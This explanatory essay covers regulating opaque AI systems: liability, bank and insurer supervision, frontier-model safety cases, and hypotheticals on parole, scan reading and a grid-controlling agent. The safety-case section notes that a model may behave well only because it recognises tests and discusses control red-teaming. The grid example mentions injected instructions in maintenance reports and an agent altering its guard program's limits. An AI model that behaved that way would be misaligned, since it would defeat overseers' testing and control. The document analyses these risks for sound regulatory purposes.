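Bathaee opposes strict liability (liability without fault) as a general rule, though he accepts a rule that works like it in the most dangerous settings. He argues that developers can't take precautions or buy suitable insurance against harms they can't foresee, and that only large companies would take the risk. His point about insurance seems too strong, because an insurer can set a price from the frequency and cost of past accidents without being able to explain them. Driverless cars already have that kind of record. His objection is stronger for new systems whose worst failures are rare.

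The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, includes a version of burden shifting. It is due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury and damage to property, so it won't help someone who has been refused a loan.

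Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and compensation can't undo some harms, such as ten years spent in prison. Liability rules also take time to become predictable. Reed and colleagues expect that courts would need several hundred decisions on driverless-car crashes to settle what standard the cars must meet, and a regulator can't wait that long. In medicine, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a 2026 review, still describes responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnoses as not fully resolved. Until courts settle the question, a regulator can require the parties to agree in writing, before anyone uses the system, who will pay for any harm.

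### What financial supervisors propose

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues combine several of these positions. For critical activities, a supervisor could require a readable model, or at least good explanations of an opaque one. A bank that prefers a more complex model would have to justify it by comparing it with simpler challengers in a range of scenarios. The supervisor could waive the explanation standard for a complex model that falls short of it, but only if the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and the explainability gap is limited.

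A waiver would come with conditions. The bank, and sometimes an outsider, would repeatedly test whether the model gives stable results. Circuit breakers would halt it automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. If a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as a flaw appeared.

The paper is more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because a bank benefits from a model that rates its loans as safe. The supervisor could allow opaque models only for certain kinds of risk and certain exposures, or apply a tougher output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement.

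Suppose a bank's assets count as 100 billion under the standard method but 50 billion under its own model. At a capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need 4 billion in capital using its model, instead of 8 billion. The Basel III floor, set at 72.5% of the standard figure, raises this to 5.8 billion, and a 90% floor would raise it to 7.2 billion. If the model is wrong and the bank really needs 8 billion, the 90% floor leaves it 0.8 billion short, compared with 4 billion if there were no floor. A supervisor can work this out without understanding the model. But the 90% floor also removes most of the benefit of a model that is right, and it doesn't help a borrower whom the model misjudges.

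The waiver's weak point is the word "limited", because explainability is a matter of degree and, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge, there is no universally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. A supervisor could make the condition more precise by listing the questions the bank must be able to answer and identifying the ones it can't. If a lender can say what change would have led to approval but can't give a stable ranking of reasons, the supervisor can describe and judge that gap. With a large language model, the bank would be unable to answer far more of the questions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that the lack of explainability may confine such models to low-risk uses.

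The International Association of Insurance Supervisors covers similar ground in a July 2025 paper, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. Its suggestions can be read as a sequence:

1. Use simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.
2. If a complex system makes the decisions, use tools such as SHAP or LIME with it and recognise their limits.
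3. If the risk is high or the tools aren't good enough, consider a simpler model instead.
4. If the system can't be relied on in unfamiliar conditions, make sure that it fails safely or hands over to a person.
5. If it still can't be explained as well as it should be, add guardrails and human oversight, and document them.

Using an opaque model only as a challenger is an attractive option. An insurer could run one alongside its readable pricing model and have staff investigate the policies on which the two differ most, so the opaque model would never set a price. Human oversight as a last resort is less reassuring, because a person who can't get an explanation is badly placed to notice mistakes. An insurer that relies on it should have to test its reviewers with planted errors and show how many they catch.

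### Documents, outside tests and safety cases for frontier models

Regulators and developers cannot wait for a full explanation of the most capable general-purpose models, so they rely on other evidence. The EU's code of practice for these models includes a form on which developers document how they built the model. Outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release. Almada (2023), in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that disclosure about how people develop and use a system is a precondition for explanations, because it makes the explanations much harder to manipulate. Regulators still cannot tell from a list of training data why a model gave a particular answer.

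A safety case ties such evidence together into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires the company to review a safety case before it releases a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability.

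In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues divided arguments for an advanced model's safety into four kinds, which depend on explanation to very different degrees. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, and support this by having experts try hard to make it cause one. The developer can also argue that its controls would stop the model even if the model tried to cause a catastrophe, and test those controls by having a team play the part of a hostile model. Neither argument requires the developer to explain why the model behaves as it does.

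A third argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe but won't. Opacity weakens this argument most, because the model may behave well in tests only because it recognises them. The fourth is that trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe, but developers must then show that the advisers are trustworthy. As models become more capable, developers will find it harder to argue that their models are unable to do damage, and will need to rely more on controls or on trust.

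A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, which should have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. The official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for over 30 years. A developer with a popular model and a release date could easily make the same assumption. The regulator should therefore have an independent reviewer try to refute the case, and should require the developer to state in advance which results would make it withdraw the model.

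### A decision sequence

A regulator who has to decide about a particular opaque system could work through five questions.

1. **Is the opaque model needed?** If a readable challenger comes within the agreed limit, use the readable model and stop here.
2. **Is the harm reversible?** If a mistake can be found and put right at a bearable cost, the regulator can allow the system on the basis of ordinary testing, with an easy appeal and compensation. If not, the next two questions matter much more.
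3. **Can anyone test the relevant failure rate?** The rate has to be for the harm that matters, among the people who would suffer it, and low enough to accept.
4. **Can the use be narrowed?** If the failure rate is too high or nobody can test it, the system might still be acceptable as an adviser, or within limits that a written program enforces. The regulator then asks questions 2 and 3 again about the narrower use.
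5. **Who answers for errors?** Someone with enough money and authority must accept responsibility before the system starts. If nobody will, the answer is no.

Regulators should prohibit a system if its mistakes are irreversible, its failure rate can't be tested and its use can't be narrowed. This order puts prohibition first where its drawbacks are smallest, and liability last because it can't repair the worst harms. How much risk to accept remains a political decision.

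### Hypothetical 1: a parole risk score

A state wants to replace its readable parole scorecard with a neural network that predicts rearrest. It tests both on 6,000 prisoners whom the parole board released. The network predicts correctly for 71% of them and the scorecard for 70%. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Before the test, the state and the regulator had agreed that a gain of less than two points would not justify an opaque model. The network is more accurate, but the whole interval is below two points, so the network is not needed and the regulator should refuse it.

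Suppose the gain had been four points. The harm is irreversible, since nobody can give a prisoner back the extra years or undo a crime by someone released too early. The failure rate can also be tested only on prisoners who were released. The board kept 4,000 of the 10,000 prisoners it considered in prison, so nobody knows how many of them would have been rearrested if released. If between 40% and 60% would have been, then between 1,600 and 2,400 people stayed in prison who would not have been rearrested. Past data cannot show whether the network would have identified them.

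The state could limit the network to bringing hearings forward, never delaying them. The board would decide without seeing the score, so the network couldn't keep anyone in prison longer than the present system does. The order of hearings could still be unfair, and the regulator would have to test for that. The state should still not use the network to decide release itself, even at four points. The prisoner and the state are opponents, and a prisoner who can't examine the main evidence can't properly answer it. Someone who cares more about preventing crime might weigh this differently, but they would have to defend the choice openly.

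### Hypothetical 2: a reader of medical scans

A hospital wants software to look for lung cancer on chest scans. No readable model is nearly as accurate as the opaque one, so the hospital needs the opaque one. A false alarm usually leads to another scan, which is unpleasant but mostly reversible, while the harm from a missed cancer may be permanent.

The failure rate can be tested because missed cancers are fairly common. Suppose radiologists miss 20% of the cancers in one set of 1,000, and the software misses 15% in a similar set. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the software is very probably better. If one scan in 100 shows cancer, each set takes 100,000 scans to collect, which is possible for a national programme. Results for smaller groups are much less certain. If only 50 of the cancers come from an older type of scanner and the software misses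 8 of them, its true miss rate on that scanner could be from about 7% to 29%. The regulator should leave that scanner out until there is more evidence.

The hospital can narrow the use by having a radiologist read every scan first and letting the software only add scans for a second look, so that the software can't dismiss a patient. The remaining danger is that radiologists become less careful because they expect the software to catch what they miss. If their own miss rate rises from 20% to 24% and the software catches half of the missed cancers, 12% of cancers still go undetected, which is clearly better than 20% without the software. If it catches only a tenth of them, 21.6% go undetected, which is slightly worse than without it. The regulator should therefore measure the whole process in a staged trial.

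The hospital should be liable to the patient for the diagnosis, and the manufacturer should reimburse the hospital if the software performs worse than promised. Under this arrangement, the regulator can approve the software as a second reader without requiring an explanation of each result. Letting the software dismiss scans on its own would require a separate application and trial.

### Hypothetical 3: a language-model agent controlling a power grid

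A grid operator wants to use a language-model agent to switch power lines and power stations on and off. The agent reads sensor data, weather forecasts and maintenance reports, and in simulations it runs the grid more cheaply than the current software. The agent would be useful, but the grid can operate without it.

The harm could be enormous. The blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and a software fault that silenced alarms in one control room contributed to it. Suppose the public will accept one such collapse in 100 years. By the 3/n rule, the operator would have to run the agent for 300 years without a collapse to show that it meets this standard. Simulators can run through years quickly, but they contain only the failures that engineers thought of, and they are unlikely to contain every maintenance report with a sentence that the agent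 could mistake for an instruction.

The operator could put a hand-written program between the agent and the switches to enforce a rule grid engineers already use, that the system must survive the loss of any single component. Suppose three identical lines, each with a capacity of 500 megawatts, together carry 900. If the agent proposed switching one off for repairs, the other two would have to carry 450 each, which is within their capacity. But if one of those then failed, the last line would have to carry all 900. The program would reject the plan until the total fell to 500 or less.

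The program needs its own sensors, and the agent must not be able to change the program's limits. Even then, the program can block dangerous actions but can't make the agent act when demand is rising and a power station has to start within minutes, so the existing control software would still have to handle emergencies. Compensation can't replace these safeguards, because estimates of US losses from the 2003 blackout range from $4 billion to $10 billion, more than many grid companies could pay.

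The regulator should refuse to let the agent control the grid. It could allow the agent to draw up maintenance schedules a week ahead, with no connection to the switches. The written program would check each schedule, and an engineer would have days rather than seconds to find a mistake before approving it.
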